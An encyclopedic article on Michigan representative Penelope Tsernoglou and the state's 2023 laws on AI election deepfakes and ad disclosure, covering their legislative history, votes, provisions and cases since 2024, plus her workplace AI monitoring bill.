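# Penelope Tsernoglou and Michigan's laws on AI election deepfakes

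## Who Penelope Tsernoglou is and why she wants rules for AI

Penelope Tsernoglou is a Democratic member of the Michigan House of Representatives from East Lansing. In 2023 she was the lead sponsor of the state's laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in elections. One, the disclosure law, requires paid political advertisements made wholly or substantially with AI to include a disclosure. Another, the deepfake ban, makes it an offence to knowingly distribute deceptive AI media of a person in the 90 days before an election, unless the media is labelled as fake. She and Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, then sponsored bills against AI-generated sexual images of real people. Those bills became law in August 2025.

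A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered by software, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. AI tools can use samples of a person's voice to generate new sentences in that voice, and similar tools can produce photographs of events that never happened. Many uses of AI in advertising are not deepfakes. For example, a campaign might use software to draw an imaginary skyline, which does not misrepresent anyone's words or actions.

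### From the county board to the House

Tsernoglou is a lawyer who studied psychology and sociology at the University of Michigan and earned her law degree in 2004 from what is now Michigan State University's law school. According to her official Michigan House Democrats biography, she then worked as a victims' advocate for End Violent Encounters, a Lansing shelter for survivors of domestic violence, stalking and sexual assault. In that job, she worked in the county's personal protection order office and the sheriff's domestic violence unit. She later became a defence lawyer for juveniles and for people who couldn't afford to hire their own.

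She served on the Ingham County Commission from 2010 to 2016, where she led the effort for two local property taxes, one for trails and one for an animal shelter. She also worked professionally in campaigning before she wrote rules for it. The Michigan Department of Education's *Legislator Details* lists her as the owner of Practical Political Consulting, a Lansing firm that Branch Politics' voter guide *Penelope Tsernoglou* (2026) describes as nonpartisan.

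Tsernoglou first ran for the state House in 2018 and lost the Democratic primary to Julie Brixie, now a colleague and ally, by 36.6% to 47.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *Penelope Tsernoglou*. She won a different seat in 2022 with 60.0% of the vote, took office in January 2023 and was re-elected in 2024 with 59.1%. In her first term, Democrats had the majority and she chaired the House Elections Committee, which considered her own AI bills. Republicans controlled the House the following term, and she moved to a minority post on an oversight subcommittee.

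Tsernoglou won a third term on 3 November 2026, according to the local news site East Lansing Info's *Analyzing East Lansing’s Election* (2026). Her party won both legislative chambers that night, which together with the governor's office gave it a "trifecta", as FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan Democrats win trifecta of power, taking control of Lansing* (2026) called it.

### Why 2023 seemed urgent to her

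Tsernoglou introduced the election bills on 12 October 2023 with Bierlein and two fellow Democrats, Noah Arbit and Ranjeev Puri. In the statement Michigan House Democrats (2023) issued that day, she said she wanted to keep voters from being "misled by fake or digitally altered content" in the 2024 election. The sponsors relied on a warning from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and others that 2024 would bring the first national campaign in which ordinary people had tools to imitate anyone's voice or make a lifelike picture of anybody doing nearly anything. People could use these tools without the skill or money that older forgery techniques took.

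There were already a few cases of deepfakes in election campaigns. Bridge Michigan, a news outlet that covered the bills, described two from the Republican presidential primary. In June 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign posted a video on social media with false images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former federal health official. A political action committee backing DeSantis then ran a television ad in which an AI version of Trump's voice attacked Kim Reynolds, the governor of Iowa, which would hold the first Republican caucus.

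No federal rule covered any of this. The Federal Election Commission was considering one, and the advocacy group Public Citizen was pressing it to act, according to the group's *Michigan Introduces Legislation to Regulate A.I. in Elections*. Texas, Minnesota, California and Washington had passed their own laws. Tsernoglou and her co-sponsors also looked to the European Union's coming AI Act and complained that the United States as a whole had lagged behind.

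### The fake Biden and the argument behind it

On 17 October 2023, five days after the bills were introduced, Tsernoglou played the Elections Committee a fake recording of President Joe Biden that a friend had made with an AI tool in about three minutes. The voice said "No more malarky," apparently in praise of her legislation. She then told her colleagues that the recording was fake.

She went on to say that AI-generated content was "currently indistinguishable from real-life images and sounds" and that the threat to elections was "imminent". The committee approved the bills the same day, though its two Republicans declined to vote and asked for more time. Put together from the hearing and her statement of the week before, her case runs roughly like this:

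1. People can no longer tell AI-made images and sound from the real thing.
2. Someone will soon use such fakes to deceive voters, and deception harms them.
3. A label gives voters the information they need and still lets the advertisement run.
4. If the legislature waits, the rules will miss the 2024 campaign.

Tsernoglou demonstrated only her claim about telling real from fake. Her demonstration showed how easily someone could make a fake, since a friend had faked the president's voice in three minutes, but not whether listeners could detect it. The clip was already suspicious because it had the president giving an opinion on a Michigan committee bill, and nobody on the committee had to distinguish it from genuine recordings. The claim also covered images, but she played only sound. A proper test would have asked listeners to judge real and fake clips in random order and counted their mistakes.

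The case for the bills does not depend on fakes being undetectable. A fake can cause enough trouble by fooling a fair number of people who half-listen to it on a phone. Tsernoglou has still kept to the stronger claim. She told 9&10 News, a television station in northern Michigan, that AI can produce a likeness that is completely fake "and you wouldn't know it".

Tsernoglou was making a forecast when she used the word "imminent." The DeSantis cases gave it some support, but even her allies admitted that they had few examples. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, told Bridge Michigan that deepfakes were "not yet prevalent" in American politics but would almost certainly become so unless legislators stepped in.

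The forecast soon looked good. In January 2024, three months after the hearing, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November and skip that week's primary, as Axios' *Top House Democrat seeks DOJ probe of AI-generated Biden robocalls* (2024) reported. Thousands of residents received the call, according to a speaker who played it at a US Senate hearing on election deepfakes. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the fake Biden dismisses the Republicans' primary as "a bunch of malarkey", by coincidence the same word Tsernoglou's friend had picked. The episode is good evidence that people would try this, and soon. It doesn't show how many voters such a call keeps at home, and her case in 2023 included no estimate of that.

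Tsernoglou offered no evidence that labels work. A voter who reads "this did not happen" is plausibly better off than one who doesn't, but it would take experiments to find out whether people notice or believe such a line. A forger who wants to deceive also has every reason to leave the label off, and the New Hampshire caller was unlikely to add one. A labelling rule works against such people only through its penalties, which is presumably why her bills included them. She described the $250 fine for an ordinary citizen's first offence as a warning. The idea that labels leave free speech intact comes more from the design of the bills, which keep labelled fakes lawful, than from anything she said at the time.

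Her point about timing was the best supported of the four, since it followed from the calendar. She told reporters after the hearing that the legislature had about two months to finish if Michigan was to regulate AI advertisements in time for the next year's campaigns. The committee's Republicans wanted to know whether a more careful text was worth missing those campaigns, which the deadline alone could not settle.

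### The 2025 letter against a federal moratorium

Tsernoglou had acted in 2023 partly because the federal government had not, but by the summer of 2025 she was worried that it would stop her from regulating AI. Congress had been working on a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. The US Senate removed the moratorium, but talk of restoring it continued, and on 7 July she and Bierlein released a letter asking Michigan's members of Congress to reject any such provision, then or later.

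In the statement from Michigan House Democrats (2025), Tsernoglou argued that local and state lawmakers had to stay free to respond to new problems because AI's capabilities were growing "exponentially". She said legislatures in all 50 states had already acted against some of the more dangerous uses of AI. She and Bierlein also had an immediate stake, because their bills on sexual deepfakes had passed the state House by 104 votes to 1 in April and were waiting in the state Senate.

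The letter covers far more than the election bills did. Its two signatories wrote about new online threats to young people, AI-generated scams aimed at the elderly, and pressure on workers and creators as the economy adopted AI. Their evidence was a "never-ending amount of horror stories" from constituents, and they gave no figures. This is a reasonable argument, as far as it goes, for leaving states free to act, since Michigan had managed to pass election rules within weeks of their introduction. It does not address the usual argument for a single national standard, which is that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules.

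### The 2026 bill on AI at work

On 23 February 2026, Tsernoglou stood with union representatives to announce House Bill 5579, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Security for Employees (RAISE) Act, and she introduced it the next day. In May 2025 she had co-sponsored a more modest forerunner, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4456* (2025), which would have let certain employers monitor staff communications only if they adopted a monitoring policy and disclosed it.

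House Bill 5579 goes well beyond disclosure. The account by the Michigan Advance reporter Davidson (2026), in *Lansing area lawmakers joins with labor unions in proposing guardrails on AI*, sets out its main terms:

- Employers could not use automated tools to make decisions about employment, except to screen large numbers of applicants against set criteria and job skills.
- They could monitor staff electronically only in defined circumstances, after telling them and getting their consent.
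- They could keep the resulting records for no more than three years, and could not sell data on employees or applicants.

Employers would also have to assess a tool's impact before adopting it and bargain with unions over monitoring that affects pay or conditions, according to Michigan Chamber's *Michigan lawmakers propose strict limits on how employers can use AI* (2026). The bill would also provide for civil sanctions and require the state to write detailed rules, according to its full title, reproduced in MichiganVotes' *2026 House Bill 5579* (2026). It would protect employees from punishment for overruling an AI tool. Tsernoglou's office gave the example of a nurse or doctor who trusts experience over an algorithm's advice.

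Her 2023 remedy was disclosure, which lets voters ignore an advertisement they know is fake. Disclosure does much less good for an employee, who still has to go to work even if she knows that software is counting her bathroom breaks, so the bill restricts what the employer may do.

Tsernoglou's reasons were privacy and bias. In the release from Michigan House Democrats (2026), she said AI tools had created a "Big Brother" environment. She also gave a hypothetical case in which a company that judged staff by their facial expressions could end up discriminating because of a flawed algorithm. The release included figures, among them that 74% of employers use some form of online monitoring, but attributed them only to "recent studies". At the news conference she gave examples rather than figures, describing body cameras worn to deter theft and pay docked when a computer mouse sits still for more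 than two minutes. These examples don't show how common such monitoring is in Michigan.

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, replied that the bill could stifle innovation and expose firms to legal risk even when they use AI responsibly. It asked for a debate based on verified facts instead of "isolated anecdotes". That was a fair request given the evidence Tsernoglou presented that February, but it answers her point about consent less well, because that point holds however many firms do the monitoring.

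In late August 2026 the bill was still in the House Economic Competitiveness Committee, with no recorded action since February, according to LegiScan's *MI HB5579* (2026). Republicans controlled the House, and all 48 of the bill's sponsors were Democrats. Tsernoglou had given copies to several Republican colleagues, but none had become a sponsor. Senator Darrin Camilleri had by then introduced a Senate bill under the same title, with 17 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors; LegiScan's *MI SB1077* (2026) shows it waiting in the Senate Labor Committee. Michigan bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislature, so unless the House takes up her bill in the last weeks of 2026, Tsernoglou will have to start again in January, with her own party in charge. President Trump's executive order seeking to limit state AI rules may still be an obstacle. She told reporters that she did not put much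 weight on the order, but accepted that the matter could end up in court.

### What she says for AI, and about its larger risks

At the February news conference, Tsernoglou and the other speakers said that they were not against AI in the workplace in general and that it could make workers' lives easier, according to Michigan Public's *Democrat-led bill looks to regulate AI workplace monitoring in Michigan* (2026). She said she wanted to work with businesses so that they used monitoring tools "properly" and "effectively", and she granted that monitoring may be justified in some areas. Her bill would also let employers use software to sort through large numbers of applications. But she made these concessions in passing, and she has said much less about AI's possible benefits to people than about its possible harms.

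Her public record on AI concerns present misuse: forged recordings, sexual images, scams and surveillance at work. It includes no statement on the larger dangers that some researchers expect from far more capable systems, such as a loss of human control. She promoted the workplace bill by telling reporters it was not a "far fetched idea" about something that might happen "sometime in the distant future". The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) is aimed at more severe harms. It would make large developers adopt safety protocols against "critical risks" from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that many AI products run on. Representative Sarah Lightner introduced it in June 2025 without co-sponsors.

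## What the 2023 election laws require and how the bills changed

Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed four of the five bills in Tsernoglou's election package on 30 November 2023, seven weeks after their introduction. House Bill 5141 is the disclosure law and House Bill 5144 is the deepfake ban. House Bill 5143 defines AI for both, and House Bill 5145 adds repeat violations of the ban to the state's sentencing guidelines. The fifth, House Bill 5142, never left a Senate committee.

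The two main bills changed a good deal during those weeks, and some accounts from the time describe penalties that never became law. For example, The Livingston Post's article on the Senate vote, *AI use disclaimers for election ads passes in Senate*, lists 93 days in jail as the penalty for a first missing label, but the Senate had just removed that penalty.

### How the law defines AI

The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 5143* (2023), whose wording became law, defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards objectives set by humans and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The system must also use input from machines and people to perceive those environments, turn its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

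The House had approved only the first part of the definition, in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5143* (2023). On its own, that part is arguably broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that forecasts turnout. According to The Livingston Post, senators tightened the definition so that the law would not accidentally cover ordinary political hyperbole, though it is hard to see how a definition of software would prevent that.

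Neither version of the definition mentions making pictures or sound, though the election laws use it only for that. A voice-cloning tool probably qualifies, since it builds a model from recordings and uses it to predict how a person would sound saying something new. But a defendant could argue that such a tool doesn't "perceive" an environment.

### The disclosure law

The disclosure law applies to any "qualified political advertisement", which the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023) defines as any paid advertisement about a candidate, election or ballot question that contains an image, audio or video made wholly or substantially with AI. The definition covers federal, state and local races and all kinds of paid placement, from search results to phone apps.

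The labeling rule applies all year, even to advertisements that don't deceive anyone or show a real person. For example, a campaign that pays to run an AI picture of an imaginary skyline must label it. The rule covers only AI-generated images, sound and video, so a campaign doesn't have to label a video of a person reading an AI-written script. The act doesn't define how much AI use counts as "substantially".

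Whoever creates the advertisement, or first publishes or distributes it, must include a clear statement that AI generated it in whole or substantially. The statement has to be in the advertisement's own language, and its form depends on the medium:

- In print or another graphic format, it must appear in letters at least as large as most of the other text.
- In audio, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning or end, for at least three seconds.
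- In video with sound, it must appear on screen for at least four seconds, and a speaker must also read it as in audio.

A first violation carries a civil fine of up to $250, and each later one a fine of up to $1,000. Every unlabelled advertisement is a separate violation, so a committee that ran five different ones could owe $250 for the first and $1,000 for each of the other four, or $4,250. The law appears to count advertisements, not the number of times each is shown. A committee that ran a single unlabelled advertisement all autumn would therefore risk only $250, a small sum compared with the price of television time.

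Recorded phone calls come under an older section of the same act, which carries a stiffer penalty. A prerecorded message that expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question must identify who paid for it. If AI generated all or a substantial part of the message, it must also include the sentence "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." Knowingly leaving that sentence out is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. The stiffer penalty may be an accident of drafting, because the older section already had it and the Senate took jail out of the new one. The fake Biden call in New Hampshire told people to skip a primary but didn't expressly call for anyone's election or defeat, so a similar call in Michigan might not need the AI sentence.

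The labelling rule for advertisements exempts satire, parody and most businesses that carry political advertising. Broadcasters may air unlabelled paid advertisements. They may also show AI material in the news if they make clear that it does not accurately represent the person's speech or conduct. Websites, newspapers and magazines that routinely carry news are exempt if they give advertisers a written policy requiring the label.

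The last exemption, an odder one, covers any business, or affiliate of a business, that the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission regulates. Nothing in the text limits it to companies that carry other people's messages. Read literally, it would let an electric utility buy its own AI-generated advertisement against a ballot question and leave off the label. Senator Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat from Royal Oak, offered the exemption just before the Senate voted.

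### The deepfake ban

The deepfake ban, in the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, covers fewer cases and punishes them more severely. It concerns "materially deceptive media", which means an image, audio or video made by AI that falsely depicts a person's speech or conduct and that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. Payment makes no difference. Distributing such media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, is an offence if all of the following are true:

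1. The distributor knows that the media falsely represents the person.
2. The distribution takes place within 90 days before an election.
3. The distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and the distribution is reasonably likely to do so.
4. The distributor intends to change how people vote by deceiving them into thinking the person really said or did it, and the distribution is reasonably likely to do that too.

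The person shown or heard in a deepfake does not have to be the candidate it is meant to hurt. A fake recording of a police chief denouncing a mayoral candidate would count. But the deepfake must target a candidate, so Tsernoglou's own deepfake of Biden, in which he only praised her bills, would have been lawful even in the last week of a campaign. The ban also doesn't cover a deepfake about a ballot question unless it is meant to hurt a candidate.

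A disclaimer makes the same media lawful. It must state that the media has been manipulated by technical means and that the person did not say or do what it shows. In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as most of the other text. In an audio recording, a speaker must read it clearly at the beginning and the end. On an image, it must be visible and readable. Anyone who made the fake by editing a real picture or recording must also cite the source of the original.

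This label differs from the one in the disclosure law, and a campaign that pays to run a deepfake of its opponent in October needs both. If the ad carried only a notice that AI generated it, the campaign could still be prosecuted, because viewers wouldn't learn from the notice that the event never happened.

A first violation of the ban is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A violation within five years of an earlier conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

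Four kinds of plaintiff can also ask a circuit court for a permanent injunction: the attorney general, the person depicted, a candidate the fake has injured or is likely to injure, and an organisation representing voters it is likely to deceive. They must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that the defendant knew the media was false. The judge first checks whether the complaint is frivolous and, if it is, can order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's costs.

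None of these plaintiffs may seek a preliminary injunction, so a court can order someone to stop distributing a fake only at the end of the case. A case that starts a few weeks before an election may well end after the election. The law is therefore mostly useful as a deterrent, and it is little help to a candidate who finds a fake of herself online ten days before the vote.

### A worked example

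Suppose Anna Reed is running for mayor. Ten days before the election, a supporter of her rival uses an AI tool to make a 20-second recording in which Reed appears to privately promise a donor that she will close the city's fire stations. She never said it. The supporter posts the clip to a neighbourhood group, hoping that people will believe it and vote against her.

He has almost certainly broken the law. He knows the clip is false, he posted it within the 90 days, and he intends to damage Reed and deceive voters. His best defence is probably that the post was not "reasonably likely" to do either, which might work if only a dozen people heard it. The disclosure law doesn't apply because he paid nothing, but it would also require him to add the AI label if he paid the platform to promote the clip.

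The result changes if one fact does:

- He reads the disclaimer at the beginning and end of the clip. The distribution is lawful, however much it annoys Reed. Reading it only at the beginning would not be enough.
- He posts the clip 100 days before the vote. The ban does not apply to that post. Anyone who knowingly reposts it two weeks later, with the same intentions, is inside the window. Whether leaving the original online counts as distributing it is less clear.
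- He splices real recordings of Reed together by hand, in ordinary editing software. The clip may be just as false and just as convincing, but no AI produced it, so the ban does not apply.
- He makes Reed promise to replace the fire engines with elephants. No reasonable listener would believe it, so it is not materially deceptive media.

The deepfake ban does not cover the elephants because they are not believable. The ban has no exemption for satire, whereas the disclosure law exempts paid parody even if people believe it. If the supporter made a deadpan joke that fooled people, he would have to rely on the fourth element and argue that he never meant to deceive voters.

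### How the bills changed

The main provisions moved as follows between 12 October 2023, when Tsernoglou introduced the bills, and final passage on 9 November:

| Provision | Introduced text | House text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements that need a label | Those by or for a candidate or committee, made "in whole or in part" with AI | The same, but made "in whole or substantially" with AI | Any paid advertisement made "in whole or substantially" with AI |
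| Penalty for an unlabelled advertisement | Jail or a fine; a felony on the third violation | The same | Fine of up to $250, then up to $1,000 |
| Other AI communications about elections | Label required | Label required | No general rule |
| Court orders against unlabelled material | Available | Available | None |
| State of mind for the deepfake ban | Knows or "recklessly disregards" | Knows | Knows |
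| Media under the deepfake ban | Any technical means except human impersonation | The same | AI only |
| Voter groups may sue over deepfakes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preliminary injunctions against deepfakes | Not available | Not available | Not available |

The House Elections Committee sent the bills on without amendment on 17 October, approving House Bill 5141 by six votes to none, according to LegiScan's *MI HB5141* (2023). Rachelle Smit of Martin, one of the two Republicans who declined to vote, said many things "could be fleshed out still" and wanted to hear from experts, Bridge Michigan reported. Later changes partly support her view. The text the committee approved, in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5141* (2023), made a third unlabelled advertisement a felony with up to two years in prison, but the legislature dropped that penalty within a month.

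Some Democrats on the committee supported the bills but were uneasy. Jamie Churches, a former teacher from Wyandotte, worried that young people trying to go viral would not understand how serious the consequences were. Dylan Wegela of Garden City wanted a clear line between "uncle Bob" making his own deepfake and political operatives who set out to mislead. Tsernoglou said she was open to improvements and invited amendments.

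Most witnesses supported the bills. The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023) lists the Department of State, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Voters Not Politicians as testifying in support. Pure Integrity for Michigan Elections indicated its opposition. In the committee testimony, the agency found concerns about the penalties and about how to target bad actors without affecting anyone else, but no arguments against the bills.

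On 31 October, Tsernoglou offered a rewritten deepfake ban that partly addressed those concerns. The original, in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144* (2023), had covered anyone who "recklessly disregards" whether media is false, which could have included someone who forwards a clip they suspect is fake. The Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5144* (2023) requires actual knowledge that the media is false. It also lets organisations representing voters sue.

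On the House floor, Republican Bierlein then amended the disclosure bill, and fellow Republican Jay DeBoyer amended the deepfake ban before voting against it. Their amendments appear to have removed Ingham County, where Lansing is, as a place where plaintiffs could always sue. The introduced bills list the county's court first, and the House's versions omit it.

The Senate made the larger changes to the disclosure law. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the House's version also required ordinary people to label AI-made images, audio and video that mentioned an election, and a second offence could mean jail. The Senate dropped that rule and replaced the criminal penalties for unlabelled advertisements with fines. It also extended the labelling rule to any paid advertisement, whoever bought it. The disclosure law now applies to private individuals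 only if they buy an advertisement or pay for recorded calls. The deepfake ban still applies to them, including teenagers, if they knowingly use a fake to change how people vote.

Senators also narrowed the ban. MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023) reproduces the amendments of 9 November, which limited the ban to AI-produced media and added a duty to cite the original source of an edited fake. The first change excluded hand-spliced recordings, which the House's version would have covered because it applied to any media that relied substantially on technical means rather than a human impersonator.

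Tsernoglou's first draft of the ban already barred courts from issuing preliminary injunctions, and the House only reworded this to stop plaintiffs from seeking them. Her disclosure bill had no such bar and let the attorney general or an injured candidate apply for a court order against unlabelled material. The Senate deleted that provision, which was apparently the package's only route to a quick order before an election.

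House Bill 5142 probably stalled because of the Senate's changes. The bill would only have added the felony for a third unlabelled advertisement to the sentencing guidelines, so it became unnecessary once the Senate removed that felony. Plural Policy's *HB 5142* (2023) records no action after the bill reached the Senate Elections and Ethics Committee on 2 November. House Bill 5145, which added repeat violations of the deepfake ban to the guidelines, passed because those violations remained a felony.

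### The votes

The House passed all five bills on 1 November 2023, and the journal published by the Michigan Legislature (2023) gives these results:

| Bill | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 5141 (disclosure law) | 59 | 51 |
| 5142 (sentencing for unlabelled advertisements) | 59 | 51 |
| 5143 (definition of AI) | 63 | 47 |
| 5144 (deepfake ban) | 60 | 50 |
| 5145 (sentencing for deepfakes) | 58 | 52 |

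All 56 Democrats voted for all five bills. Between two and seven Republicans joined them on each bill, always including Bierlein and Brian BeGole. Joseph Aragona, a Republican who had co-sponsored the package, voted against it and had his name taken off each bill.

The Senate passed the four surviving bills on 9 November by 20 votes to 16. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023) shows that every Democrat voted for the deepfake ban, 16 Republicans voted against it and two Republicans were absent. The House accepted the Senate's changes the same day, by 60 to 46 on the disclosure law and 61 to 45 on the ban.

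The House had also voted to give the bills immediate effect, but that requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Senate Democrats could not reach on their own. The laws took effect on 13 February 2024, early enough for that year's campaigns, as Tsernoglou had wanted.

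## How the election laws have worked since 2024

Michigan's AI election laws have rarely been used since they took effect in February 2024. One state Senate candidate has sued over deepfakes of himself, and there have been at least two complaints about missing labels. Most of the AI material in the state's campaigns has been open satire, which the laws largely do not restrict.

### The deepfakes of Jason Tunney

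Jason Tunney, a Saginaw lawyer, was seeking the Republican nomination for a vacant state Senate seat in December 2025 when a website and a Facebook page presented him as a gay candidate backed by a transgender group. Fake videos showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ+ messages. Tunney is a conservative who is married to a woman. The videos carried no label, according to Michigan News Source.

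The primary was on 3 February 2026, so the videos fell within the 90 days covered by the deepfake ban. They otherwise fit the ban well, since they showed conduct that never happened and were likely to put off conservative voters. A prosecutor would still have to identify the distributor and prove that they meant to deceive people. The group's name was a pun on Tunney's, which would help a defendant who said the videos were a joke.

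Tunney said the Michigan State Police were investigating. The attorney general's office said it was not investigating at that point. His three Republican rivals denied any part in the videos, though one of them, Chadwick Twillman, had at first defended such material as free speech.

Tunney won the primary anyway, with more than half the vote in the unofficial results reported in Michigan Public's *Table set for high stakes Michigan Senate special election* (2026). He lost the special election in May to the Democrat Chedrick Greene, and by October the two were competing for the seat again, according to the news coverage listed in Planet Detroit's *Campaign Money*. We can't tell from his primary win how many votes he lost because of the videos.

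He also sued. MLive's *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit* describes the defendant as "a controversial right-wing personality" and the injury as damage to Tunney's reputation. The deepfake ban lets a victim seek an injunction but not money, so the claim must rest on some other law, most likely defamation. An injunction would have done little for him because the website and Facebook page had already disappeared.

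### Martin Luther King endorses a candidate

In June 2024 a clip appeared on the TikTok account of Anthony Hudson, a Republican running for Congress in Michigan's 8th District. In it, a voice introduced as Martin Luther King's said it had "another dream", which was Hudson's election, and a voice sounding like Hudson's then approved the message. Hudson apologised after the clip drew criticism. According to Lansing City Pulse (2024), he said a volunteer had given his login details to a friend, who used AI to imitate both voices without Hudson's knowledge.

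The clip went up less than 90 days before the August primary, but the ban almost certainly did not cover it. The voice explained that King had come back from the dead to speak, which no reasonable listener would believe. The ban also requires an intent to harm a candidate, and this clip praised one. If Hudson's account is right, the clip also contained a fake of Hudson himself, which was more believable, but whoever made it was trying to help him.

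A convincing fake endorsement from a living celebrity or union leader could escape the ban in the same way. A prosecutor might argue that helping one candidate necessarily harms the others, though that argument seems weak. The disclosure law wouldn't cover the clip either if a campaign posted it on its own account without paying to promote it.

### Nesbitt's tractor

Aric Nesbitt, the Republican leader in the state Senate, released three entirely AI-generated advertisements in June 2026 while running for governor. In one, he drives a tractor towards Governor Whitmer, who has fallen to the ground. In another, the Statue of Liberty appears to crush the mayor of New York. Hermani (2026) reported in Bridge Michigan's *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* that all three carried the required disclaimers. At the end of the tractor video, an AI version of the attorney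 general, Dana Nessel, tells viewers that the whole video is AI-generated and shows "speech and conduct that did not occur". The statement includes both labels that Michigan's two laws require.

The advertisements would probably have been lawful without a label, because the disclosure law exempts satire and nobody would think that Nesbitt had really driven a tractor at the governor. His campaign labelled them anyway, which is some evidence that the laws influence campaigns that want to stay out of trouble. But the label did not address the main complaint about the video, which was that it promoted political violence (Dailey, 2026, *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked*).

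Nesbitt left the race later that month, after President Trump endorsed John James. Another Republican candidate, Perry Johnson, published a six-minute video. In it, Johnson tackles James on a golf course and pulls off his face, which turns out to be a mask worn by the leading Democrat.

Another of the year's AI videos showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, setting fire to a chair. Kevin Kijewski, a Republican candidate for attorney general, posted it. El-Sayed had to explain that it wasn't him, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *US senate candidate El-Sayed touches on AI deepfake spreading online*. A person could set fire to a chair, so this video comes closer to what the ban covers than Nesbitt's tractor video does. Whether it broke the law would depend on when Kijewski posted it, whether he labelled it and whether he meant people to believe it.

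### Two complaints about missing labels

In June 2026, Michigan Values PAC spent $365,000 on cable advertisements in the Democratic primary for Michigan's 7th Congressional District. One attacked Bridget Brink, a former ambassador to Ukraine, as Trump's "handpicked ambassador" and showed Trump with a folder that had her picture on it. A Brink supporter complained to the state that AI had produced the image and that the advertisement didn't say so.

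The PAC denied using AI. Reporters ran the advertisement through two detection tools, and neither found strong signs of AI, according to Michigan Advance's *Brink attacks Maasdam after supporter files complaint over alleged AI use* (2026). Detection tools make mistakes, so these results don't settle whether the PAC used it. The dispute shows why the disclosure law is awkward. The duty to label depends on how somebody made a picture, and outsiders often can't tell. If an editor pasted Brink's photograph onto the folder by hand, the advertisement needed no AI label, even though viewers would have seen the same image.

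The other complaint was about unlabelled AI pictures, not a deepfake. Henry Yanez, a city council member in Sterling Heights, said his city had used them to promote a local tax vote. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Complaint claims Michigan city misled voters with AI images of fantasy projects*, he objected in particular to a picture that made a planned $10 million pickleball centre look like the Parthenon. The city asked the state to dismiss the complaint, saying it had only given residents information.

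That reply doesn't fit the disclosure law very well, because the law covers any paid advertisement about a ballot question, including one that doesn't tell people how to vote. The city would have a better defence if it had not paid to place the material, or if AI had not made a substantial part of it.

Reports differ on how often anyone has used the laws. Jackson (2026), in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*, counted one use, Tunney's lawsuit. State officials told Bridge Michigan in July 2026 that they had received one campaign finance complaint about undisclosed AI. That complaint is separate from the lawsuit, because complaints about labels go to the Department of State rather than to a judge.

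Even so, the officials' figure looks too low. The letter about Yanez's complaint is dated 10 March, so whatever its year, it came before the Brink complaint of June 2026. That makes at least two complaints, unless the officials left out Yanez's, perhaps because they had dismissed it. Neither count includes a fine or a prosecution.

### Why federal candidates escape the disclosure law

The Department of State does not apply the disclosure law to federal candidates, although the law names federal office and its sponsors meant it to cover federal campaigns. The law is part of the Michigan Campaign Finance Act, and a department spokeswoman told Bridge Michigan that the act's definition of "candidate" excludes people running for federal office.

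A court might not agree with the department's reading, because judges usually try to give every word in a law some effect, and this reading gives the word "federal" little effect. The law also covers advertisements about an election, not just those about a candidate. The department seems to accept that this leaves a question open, because it is reviewing whether the law might apply to spending on federal races by other groups, and the Brink complaint depends on the answer.

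The Federal Election Campaign Act may be a second obstacle. Elias Law Group's *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI* warned campaigns of "material questions" about whether the act overrides Michigan's laws in federal races. Those questions also apply to the deepfake ban, but the department's argument about definitions does not, because the ban is in a different statute, the Michigan Election Law. So an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate for the US Senate may be a crime in Michigan even if an ordinary AI advertisement about the same candidate needs no label.

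This is a large gap, because the fakes that led Tsernoglou to seek the laws came from a presidential primary. Under the department's reading, a presidential candidate who paid for such an advertisement today would not have to disclose the use of AI.

### What the sponsors say now

Tsernoglou told Jackson that she and her colleagues hadn't known how the technology would evolve or anticipated some of its "negative uses". She had worried about fakes that trick voters, but most of what appeared in Michigan was over-the-top satire. After Nesbitt's tractor video, she told Bridge Michigan that the sponsors "hadn't even considered" that AI advertisements might incite political violence, and that she would want to take "a second look" at that.

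A second look seems unlikely to achieve much, because disclosure doesn't make a violent image less violent and American courts allow states to punish incitement only in narrow circumstances. Minnesota has a heavier penalty for people who distribute deepfakes with intent to cause violence or bodily harm, but its law covers only realistic fakes, so it probably wouldn't apply to the tractor either.

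Bierlein is more satisfied. He pointed to a video in which AI versions of Republican candidates and insiders make puns on the name of Mike Cox, a candidate for governor. He told Jackson that its makers could easily have had the same people say something serious and damaging, and he credits the law with preventing that. John Sellek, a Lansing public relations consultant, agrees that the state has not seen many "fully faked" advertisements.

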